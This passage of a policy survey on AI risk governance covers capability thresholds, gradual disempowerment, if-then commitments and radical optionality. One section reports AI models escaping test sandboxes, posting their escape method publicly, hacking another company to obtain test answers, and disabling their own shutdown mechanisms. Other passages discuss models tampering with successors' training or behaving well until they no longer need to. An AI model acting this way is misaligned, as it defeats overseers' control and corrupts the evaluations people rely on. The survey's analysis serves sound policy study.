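Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This objection is more fundamental, because it challenges the idea of regulating models by what they can do. SB 1047 would have applied strict standards to a very expensive model even if it only drafted letters for the benefits agency, but none to a cheap model that stopped the agency's payments.

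Gov. Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

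Defenders of thresholds can reply that thresholds target only the worst outcomes and leave other harms to other laws. Newsom's own message offers some support for this, since he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The European Union combines the approaches in a single act, which regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Rules for the model itself are also useful for a practical reason, since its developer cannot foresee every office where someone will use it.

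This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds neglect ordinary harms, as long as legislators pass the other laws. It does not address the case of a small model that someone puts in a position to cause a catastrophe. Whether that can happen depends on how sound the argument for bounded harm is.

### How well the argument holds up

Weak systems often fail without anyone noticing. Carlini points out that a person given a job beyond their ability will usually say so, whereas a model will try it and fail without mentioning it. This is less true of the few recent models that rarely guess. Companies already use models to screen tenants and job applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected. Errors can therefore persist for much longer than proponents of this view assume. To cause a catastrophe, the errors would also have to affect something vital and stay hidden until the damage was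 done. For example, a model that advised most of a country's hospitals on drug doses might kill a great many people if nobody noticed its mistakes for years, even if it could not plan or deceive.

An off switch only prevents harm that has not happened yet. According to Carlsmith, a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. Most software has little power, but a system in control of nuclear weapons could kill millions of people within an hour. Some critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, including Bundy, feared that even a missile defence would set off a nuclear war by responding to a false alarm. Carlsmith's limit is therefore reassuring only when people have given the system little power.

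Anthropic partly concedes this point in its policy, which sets "capability or usage" thresholds. The threshold for misaligned systems requires only a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, provided that people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The main example is a model that an AI company uses widely in its own work, which might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A system with no capacity for subterfuge would still fall outside this threshold, however much people relied on it and whatever access it had.

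The claim that weak systems don't adapt to get around correction is probably the most secure. Carlsmith mentions computer viruses and pathogens as closer analogies to a power-seeking agent than nuclear contamination, because they replicate themselves. But viruses and pathogens have no plans or intelligence. People can do the adapting for a system, however. A criminal can rewrite phishing messages when a filter starts to catch them, and officials can keep a failing system running, as Indiana's governor did. The argument is about systems acting on their own, so it gives little reason to worry less about misuse.

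Experts disagree most about whether highly capable systems would escape human correction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development to give people time to build countermeasures, so he would extend much of the optimism about weak systems to strong ones, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance.

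*Loss of control*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview was told to break out of a restricted computing environment and email a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. A few months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment without being told to and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. In other experiments, models disabled their own shutdown mechanisms to finish a task.

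These models got around the controls on them, but apparently only to complete the task at hand. METR noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a system trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power. 80,000 Hours warns against taking much comfort from this, because such behaviour might appear only in more advanced systems, which might also be better at hiding it. The warning is fair, but it means the lack of evidence can't settle the question either way.

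The incidents also make it harder to divide systems into weak ones that people can correct and strong ones that they can't. The leading models of late 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. A system may therefore learn to escape its restrictions well before it can do most office jobs reliably.

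## The view that modest harms can add up to catastrophe

Some philosophers and AI researchers think weak AI systems could together cause a catastrophe, even if no single failure was bad enough to make people change course. A country may use thousands of these systems at once, and the damage they do can overlap. People who argue that weak systems can do only limited harm are considering one system at a time.

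### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. She calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe would come from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, and accumulative if smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

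Her accumulative route has four steps.

1. Various AI systems cause local disturbances, such as job losses in one industry or a flood of fake videos.
2. The disturbances spread, because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another.
3. They make each other worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to recover.
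4. Past some threshold, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fabricated. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are busy with their own crises.

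The scenario's weak point is its trigger, a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. This makes it hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. A more convincing scenario would start with an ordinary shock, such as a bad storm, and explain why society could no longer cope with it. The scenario also mixes levels of capability. Today's systems can produce fake videos and support mass surveillance, but eliminating 40% of jobs would probably take much more reliable systems.

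Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, specifies that the harms must interact so that their combined effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects. If disinformation alone did 10 units of harm and cyberattacks alone did 10, the two together would have to do far more than 20. That could happen if, say, attackers shut down several hospitals and false reports kept patients away from the ones still open.

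Bales assumes that AI will match or exceed people at many tasks, but also that no single actor dominates the world and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the power-seeking systems that worry Carlsmith. He leaves out ways in which AI might reduce the harms, for example by helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. The omission is reasonable because he aims to show that the danger is plausible enough to study, but it means his argument is little help in estimating how likely the danger is.

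### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control of its future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts by observing that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Governments need workers who pay taxes, officials and soldiers who carry out orders, and enough public consent to govern. Companies need employees and customers. A government that badly neglects its people therefore tends to lose support it needs.

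Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, the institution needs them a little less and has a little less reason to look after them. Nobody has to plan this, and the AI systems don't have to seek power. The process takes place in three parts of society and requires a different level of AI capability in each.

| Part of society | What AI takes over | Why people lose influence | Capability required |
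|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Jobs, then business decisions | Companies need fewer workers, and governments rely less on taxing wages | Better value than human workers in most jobs, including skilled ones |
| Culture | Much of what people read and watch, and some of their relationships | Ideas can spread without people to create them or pass them on | Current systems can already do much of this |
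| State | Policy advice, administration and security | Governments need less cooperation from officials, soldiers and the public | Current systems can give advice and write drafts; replacing most officials and soldiers would take far more capable ones |

Changes in one part speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and media that make the public and politicians more favourable to AI, and this support makes it easier to replace more workers.

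The table shows that this view is only partly about moderately capable systems. The economic step, which matters most, requires AI that can replace most workers. The models Epoch AI tested in late 2026 could not yet meet its standard for employees.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs. Countries that live off oil offer a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. Those two countries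 are therefore better examples of relative than absolute disempowerment. The paper proposes taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so.

### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, described a related process. His argument starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easy to test which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but much harder to test whether that vote would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, police can measure reported crimes more easily than the crimes they prevent.

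Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse, because it can try an enormous number of strategies. A police force might reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. At first, people notice such tricks and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, and the AI that helps them is also optimising for something measurable.

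Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He also points out that if society fixes small failures well, it may never have a medium-sized one that would persuade it to do more.

The second half of his account is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well until they no longer need to. These systems would have to be highly capable, so this half is closer to Carlsmith's argument. It ends with many automated systems failing together when people can't manage without them.

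### Automating a benefits system

The benefits agency can illustrate how these arguments fit together. Suppose it automates one task after another while AI spreads through the rest of the economy.

| Stage | Capability required | What people lose | How they could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model decides claims | Very little, as simple formulas have done this | Caseworkers' practice with ordinary cases | Staff who hear appeals can spot errors, and the remaining caseworkers can take the work back |
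| A model also decides appeals | Enough to weigh evidence in unusual cases | An independent check on the first decision | Courts and journalists can expose errors, but the agency may have to hire and train new staff |
| A model drafts the rules | Expert knowledge of policy | Officials who understand the rules well enough to rewrite them | The legislature can repeal the rules if it can find people to write new ones |
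| AI does most of the work in the economy | Better value than most workers | Their importance to the government as workers and taxpayers | They can still vote, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them |

Christiano's worry appears at the second stage. Suppose ministers judge the agency by how many appeals succeed. The agency can lower that number by making fewer mistakes or by making appeals harder to win. At the third stage, a model that drafts rules might learn that a longer form reduces spending, and the agency's figures would not show how many eligible people had given up on the form.

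Sienicki and Sienicki offer a useful test of how serious this is. Survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. The first three stages don't meet the second condition because people could still reverse them, although each stage makes this slower and more expensive. Only the fourth might meet both conditions, and it depends on highly capable AI. The earlier stages still matter because they affect how many people could still run the agency, or even tell that it was going wrong.

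On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to go back after the fourth stage. He imagined people delegating work to something like 100 billion AI employees. Humans would then have no other way to get the work done, and nearly all the workers would be AI systems that did not want to be replaced. This explanation depends on the systems having such preferences, a stronger assumption than gradual disempowerment requires.

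### Would people push back?

The most obvious objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in 2023. Countries also have very different institutions, so Jedlička doubts they would all drift into the same permanent condition. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, might soften the effect of job losses.

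The historical examples are less reassuring than they look. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and people would lose that leverage once AI had replaced most workers, so resistance is more likely to succeed early. Resistance might also cause serious conflict. Jedlička thinks some of the most consequential disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

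*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of the mechanism but predicts a different result. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could also ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. On this view, power would probably end up with a small group of people, unless the AI systems were misaligned. The essay gives a rough guess that a disaster of either kind is ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI.

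This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no capital could still lose it. The objection also depends on AI systems not acquiring property. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, replying to a critic on LessWrong, expected the critic's assumption about AI rights to be the first to start failing.

The essay adds that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerged, when they would understand the problems better and have powerful AI to help. There are two main replies. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might not feel any loss, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge cultural change. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since contented people would no longer count as evidence against it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the more testable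 claim that governments keep turning to visible emergencies while slower losses continue. It describes a world that already has artificial general intelligence, but governments could have the same weakness well before then.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor consider harms such as inequality extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They say that their focus on these harms, rather than on a takeover, roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, although her account relies more on attackers and theirs on "the current path of capitalism". They expect AI to spread over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. But that time helps only if people use it while they still have leverage, and gradual disempowerment is a theory of why they might not.

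Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most of the institutions it disrupted recovered, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent.

### Measuring lost influence

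None of these accounts identifies a measurable point of no return. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. Without them, it is hard to tell a dangerous trend from an ordinary change in how people work.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the share of popular content that AI produces and the complexity of legislation, which might show whether people can still follow it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects similar indicators. However, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that heavy use of AI does not always mean a loss of control. A programmer whose AI writes all her code may be able to do more of what she wants. The post suggests interviewing users and looking for people who rubber-stamp the AI's decisions.

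In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring which groups have enough power to settle a decision. Suppose five people hear appeals at the benefits agency and decide by majority. Any three of them can settle a case, so there are ten possible winning groups of three. If a model replaces one person, four of the ten groups are still entirely human. After a second replacement, only one is. The third replacement looks the same as the first two, but it leaves no entirely human group and gives the models control, because the three models can outvote the two remaining people.

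This measure works best when decisions follow clear rules. It could easily miss a person who always agrees with the AI, although Moon and Boudreaux warn that AI can gain influence by shaping which options people see. Their model has a formal end state in which a single group decides everything. People might lose any practical way back long before then, so a government can't use the end state to decide when to stop. Their recommendation to test whether organisations could restore human decision-making seems more useful. For example, the agency could have its staff process a week's claims without the AI and see how far they got.

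*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It connects these signs to the larger theory through competition. People working with AI might produce work that reflects their values less well than the work they would have done alone, but still win business because they work faster.

### Shared causes

Researchers often treat today's harms and existential risks as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a mistake if today's harms can grow into existential ones. A weaker version of her argument rests only on the possibility that both have the same causes. Competition can push an agency to replace caseworkers with software that isn't ready, and an AI company to release a dangerous model before a rival does. Weak accountability lets the agency and the company leave other people to bear the harm.

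Social media shows how the two causes can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor note that TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, while regulators were slow to act. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a faulty car did, and researchers still disagree about the algorithms' effects. After a car crash, investigators can often trace the harm to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers.

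Rules that make organisations explain and answer for their automated decisions could therefore help claimants now and make later losses of control easier to notice. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, because a sudden takeover would need a faster response than sector regulators could give. A better appeals process at the benefits agency would do little to stop a system trying to escape human control.

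## The case for preparing before more capable systems arrive

In 1980 David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in Britain, described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The benefits agency has this problem with its model. Before it signs the contract, it can insist on almost any terms, but without a record of the model's errors it doesn't know which terms it needs. Five years later it has that record, but it may have dismissed the caseworkers who could take the work back.

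The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do no good, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Several AI companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models might help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, without knowing whether these were necessary.

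### How lead time makes preparation worthwhile

Preparation is valuable mainly because institutions are slow. If a government could pass a law, hire inspectors and build defences in the week after a danger appeared, it could save its money until then. A simple calculation captures this. Preparing pays if

cost < p × q × e × D

where p is the chance that the danger arrives, q is the chance that it arrives before anyone could build a response from nothing, e is the share of the damage that preparation averts, and D is the damage. Suppose that preparation costs 1 unit and would avert a fifth of a loss of 100 units, and that q is 0.5. The right-hand side is then p × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10p, so preparation breaks even when the danger is 10% likely.

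The value of q depends on how long a response takes and how much warning people get. Suppose a response takes three years, and the first clear warning is equally likely to come at any time in the six years before the danger. The warning then comes too late half the time, so q is 0.5. Other assumptions change q a lot.

| Time to build a response | Warning before the danger | q | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
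| 3 years | 0 to 6 years | 0.5 | 10% |
| 3 years | 0 to 3 years, because AI improves twice as fast | 1 | 5% |
| 1 year | 0 to 6 years | 0.17 | 30% |
| 3 months | 0 to 6 years | 0.04 | Above 100%, so preparing never pays |

Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how bad a danger is and still disagree about preparing for it, because one of them expects AI to improve faster or governments to move more slowly. (Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate p meaningfully, but the calculation still shows what someone has to believe for preparation to make sense.)

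*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives reasons to think q is high. Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft suitable legal powers. Institutions also tend to react late to exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, doubling about every three years.

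Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, the other 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over". That greatly overstates the benefit in the example above, where successful preparation would avert 20 units of damage. A 5% chance of success is therefore worth 1 unit, which only just covers the cost.

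A measure with a 5% chance of working would have to avert damage worth 20,000 times its cost when it worked to return a thousand times its cost in expectation. A $100 million programme would have to avert $2 trillion of damage. This is possible for a disaster on the scale of covid-19. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) quotes an estimate that covid-19 had reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. But once a government has funded the best measures, it will get less from the next ones, so the argument supports a large budget better than an unlimited one.

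### Dangers that may be decades away

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread gradually, and they see no need to plan for what comes after that. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of rapid self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. But it argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that preparation would make sense even on a much slower schedule. It guesses that comparing AI with electricity implies a delay of 50 to 100 years, and gives four examples of problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled.

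- A large nuclear power programme could have slowed climate change, but one that started now might take decades to succeed.
- The US federal debt has reached $36 trillion, and past governments could have spent less.
- Some bacteria resist almost all antibiotics, and doctors could have prescribed the drugs less freely.
- Homes in major cities have become unaffordable to most people, and the cities could have built more of them.

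The group accepts that distant benefits should get less weight because early action is less likely to succeed, but says they should still get some weight.

The examples show that some responses take so long that even decades of notice can be too little, but they are a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about electricity. In all four cases people could have named a sensible remedy at the time, whereas nobody in 1780 could have written useful safety rules for power stations, so e in the calculation would have been close to zero. It is also easy to remember the warnings that people should have heeded and forget the ones that came to nothing.

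The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore strongest for measures that don't depend on detailed predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the group counts as "maybe 75% allies", mostly agree with it on these measures. Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

### Rules that produce evidence

Several of those measures also help with the evidence dilemma by providing information. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can get stuck if they demand too much evidence before regulating, because some regulation is needed to produce the evidence.

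Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is hardly a reason to postpone labels, which help people find out whether it is.

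Without such rules, the available evidence will tend to be incomplete in predictable ways. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers also warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court. And some disasters have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

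Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals, most of which involve documentation. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, monitor how people use the models and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, so a company that had taken fewer precautions would face more legal risk. Because companies would have to record the dangers they find, they also couldn't protect themselves by keeping no record.

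The case for preparing early is strong for a register, which costs little and might even save money by showing that a danger is not developing. It is weaker for independent risk assessments, which take time and skilled people. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures on their list, but those measures would still be a new burden for a small developer that has made no such promise.

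They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The wording is strikingly similar, but people can use the same words sincerely, and correctly, about a risk that turns out to be small. The disagreement may also be narrower than the comparison suggests. One of the main articles they criticise, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, calls for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though it doesn't give regulators any particular role in these.

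### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy called "radical optionality" that is based on light measures of this kind. Governments would avoid overregulating AI for now but quickly build the capacity to regulate it well later. The argument depends on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
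2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

The first assumption concerns p and the fourth concerns q. The second explains why Winter and Bullock prefer general capacity to detailed rules, since a rule aimed at the wrong problem averts little damage. Their example is a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They defend the third by pointing out that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

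| Measure | How it would work | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers privately send an agency their test results and security details | The agency must keep the information safe |
| Transparency | Developers publish their safety policies for outsiders to examine | Publishing too much could reveal trade secrets |
| Audits | Independent auditors check whether a policy is adequate and whether the company follows it | More work for companies than reporting |
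| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report a serious danger to a designated agency, even if nobody has broken a law | Some employees might bring frivolous lawsuits or take trade secrets |
| Flexible definitions | An agency decides, and regularly updates, which models a law covers | Legislators have less direct control |
| Security | Governments set standards for protecting models from theft and share intelligence about threats | Companies may ignore voluntary standards |
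| Hiring | Governments pay experts more, hire faster and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies | Taxpayers' money |

Some preparatory measures would require very little work. Winter and Bullock calculate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

California's vetoed SB 1047, with its $100 million training-cost cut-off, shows why advocates of early preparation want flexible definitions. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. An agency could have changed the cut-off much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill.

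The best argument for general capacity is probably that it makes waiting safer. In the earlier table, reducing the response time from three years to one raised the break-even probability from 10% to 30%. A government that already has experts and information can therefore leave many specific rules until it knows more, instead of having to guess early or risk being late.

Most of these measures apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they would have done little about Michigan's fraud-detection software. An agency with more technical staff might have caught the errors sooner, but only if it had been responsible for systems that nobody considered advanced.

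### If-then commitments

Radical optionality leaves open when a government should start to regulate. An if-then commitment settles this in advance. It is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or event appears. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, sets out one such commitment in detail, roughly as follows.

> If a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not release or even keep the model until it can.

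Karnofsky has in mind a person with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%. A developer without the safeguards would probably have to pause development as its models approached this level.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached the capability level that triggers safeguards. The most direct test would be to ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help, which would be unacceptable. Researchers could instead give them similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. The usual test is a set of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is much easier than guiding someone through the whole process, so a model that does badly is probably not close to the trigger, but one that does well may not be close either. Developers can allow for this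 uncertainty by requiring the safeguards early, once a model seems to be getting close.

One advantage of the design is that people can accept it without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. People who expect them soon can expect safeguards soon too, while those who think they will never arrive can assume that companies will pay for little more than the tests. However, companies would save less than this suggests, because strong safeguards take time to develop and a company has to start work on them before it knows whether it will need them.

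Developers may also set the triggers badly. Karnofsky expected many of the early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different problem by imagining triggers people might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or only pretending to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause. A company could reply that the 2020 triggers were too crude, since deception in an artificial experiment may not make a model dangerous. That may well be true, but a company can say something similar whenever one of its models meets a trigger, so triggers do little to constrain a company that can change them on its own.

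In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and Karnofsky, who by then worked at the company, supported the change. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original aims was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He says the promises did not have to be ironclad to achieve this, as long as a company would be embarrassed to break them.

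This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Karnofsky had already written in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would eventually be necessary. He had also suggested an escape clause for companies with less careful competitors. Still, a company has less reason to be embarrassed about missing a standard if it can rewrite the standard first. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep. But it worries that some of the 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

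Karnofsky also says that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than risks that build up through many smaller incidents. Triggers based on a model's capabilities would miss most of what could go wrong at the benefits agency. But the agency could use a trigger based on how much authority a model has. For example, if a model decided more than a tenth of claims without review, the agency would have to keep enough caseworkers to process a month's claims by hand. This would be far easier to check than a trigger about weapons advice.

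### Societal adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to become harder to control through its developers, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government would struggle to supervise a growing number of developers, some of whom would release models without safeguards.

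This is why Bernardi and colleagues emphasise adaptation, which does not involve changing the models. They compare it to adapting to climate change, which people do alongside cutting emissions. Adaptation is a continuing three-step cycle.

1. Identify and assess the risks, including ones that may appear later.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best responses into practice and measure how well they work, then return to the first step.

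Suppose terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid. In the first step, a government might test an unreleased model and learn that the model can find flaws in the grid's software. In the second, the government would look for defenses. International agreements to track and prosecute attackers would help make attacks harder to carry out, AI that finds and repairs flaws would help stop them from succeeding, and backup power for hospitals would help limit the damage. In the final step, the government might cut the power in a drill and discover that some hospitals' generators run for only six hours.

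Developers can give the government more time to prepare by releasing a model in stages. The most advanced models are usually more capable than publicly available ones, so defenders with early access may be able to fix flaws before attackers find them.

Another advantage of adaptation, which the earlier calculation leaves out, is that some measures are useful even if the AI danger never arrives. For example, hospital generators also help in storms. If that protection is worth 0.6 units and the generators cost 1, the danger from AI only has to justify the remaining 0.4. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even probability falls from 10% to 4%.

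The main difficulty is that AI can become more dangerous every few months, while societies can be slow to respond. They took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, even though those dangers were not growing quickly. AI also often contributes to harm less directly than smoking does, which makes it harder to measure whether a response has worked. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to safeguards on models, and it would probably be a poor substitute for them when harms are fast or irreversible.

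### Using new powers too late or too readily

A government can build an expert agency and then fail to use it. One reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter case for radical optionality, commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. If a government has only a 50% chance of using what it has prepared, the expected benefit halves, and the break-even probability in the original example rises from 10% to 20%.

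Putting an if-then rule into law would make inaction harder, but legislators would have to guess early what the trigger should be, and radical optionality is largely meant to avoid such guesses. One compromise would be a trigger that forces a decision without dictating the outcome. For example, if an agency found that a model had a listed capability, the legislature would have to vote within 30 days on whether to act.

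The opposite worry is that governments will use new powers too readily, or against their opponents. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they accept that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

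Winter and Bullock also argue that reporting duties and better hiring are not easily abused. This is mostly right, though an agency that knows a company's security details and internal test results could still use that information to pressure the company. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians to prevent this, which would not help if those politicians were responsible for the abuse. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has long regulated technology companies, at will. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build the expert staff that radical optionality requires.

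Bullock concedes he can't promise that no government will abuse its new authority. He replies that public demand for regulation may surge anyway if AI improves quickly, and that companies might then prefer a government capable of competent, targeted regulation. An unprepared government would probably have to rely more on the emergency powers that he and Winter are reluctant to expand.

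## The case against early restriction

A government that accepts every argument for preparation must still decide whether to limit what companies build or release before any harm has occurred. Opponents of such early restriction fall into two groups. One would rely on existing law and wait for harm to appear. The other wants a great deal done now, but with most of the effort going into hospitals, power grids and public agencies rather than limits on AI companies.

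### Permissionless innovation

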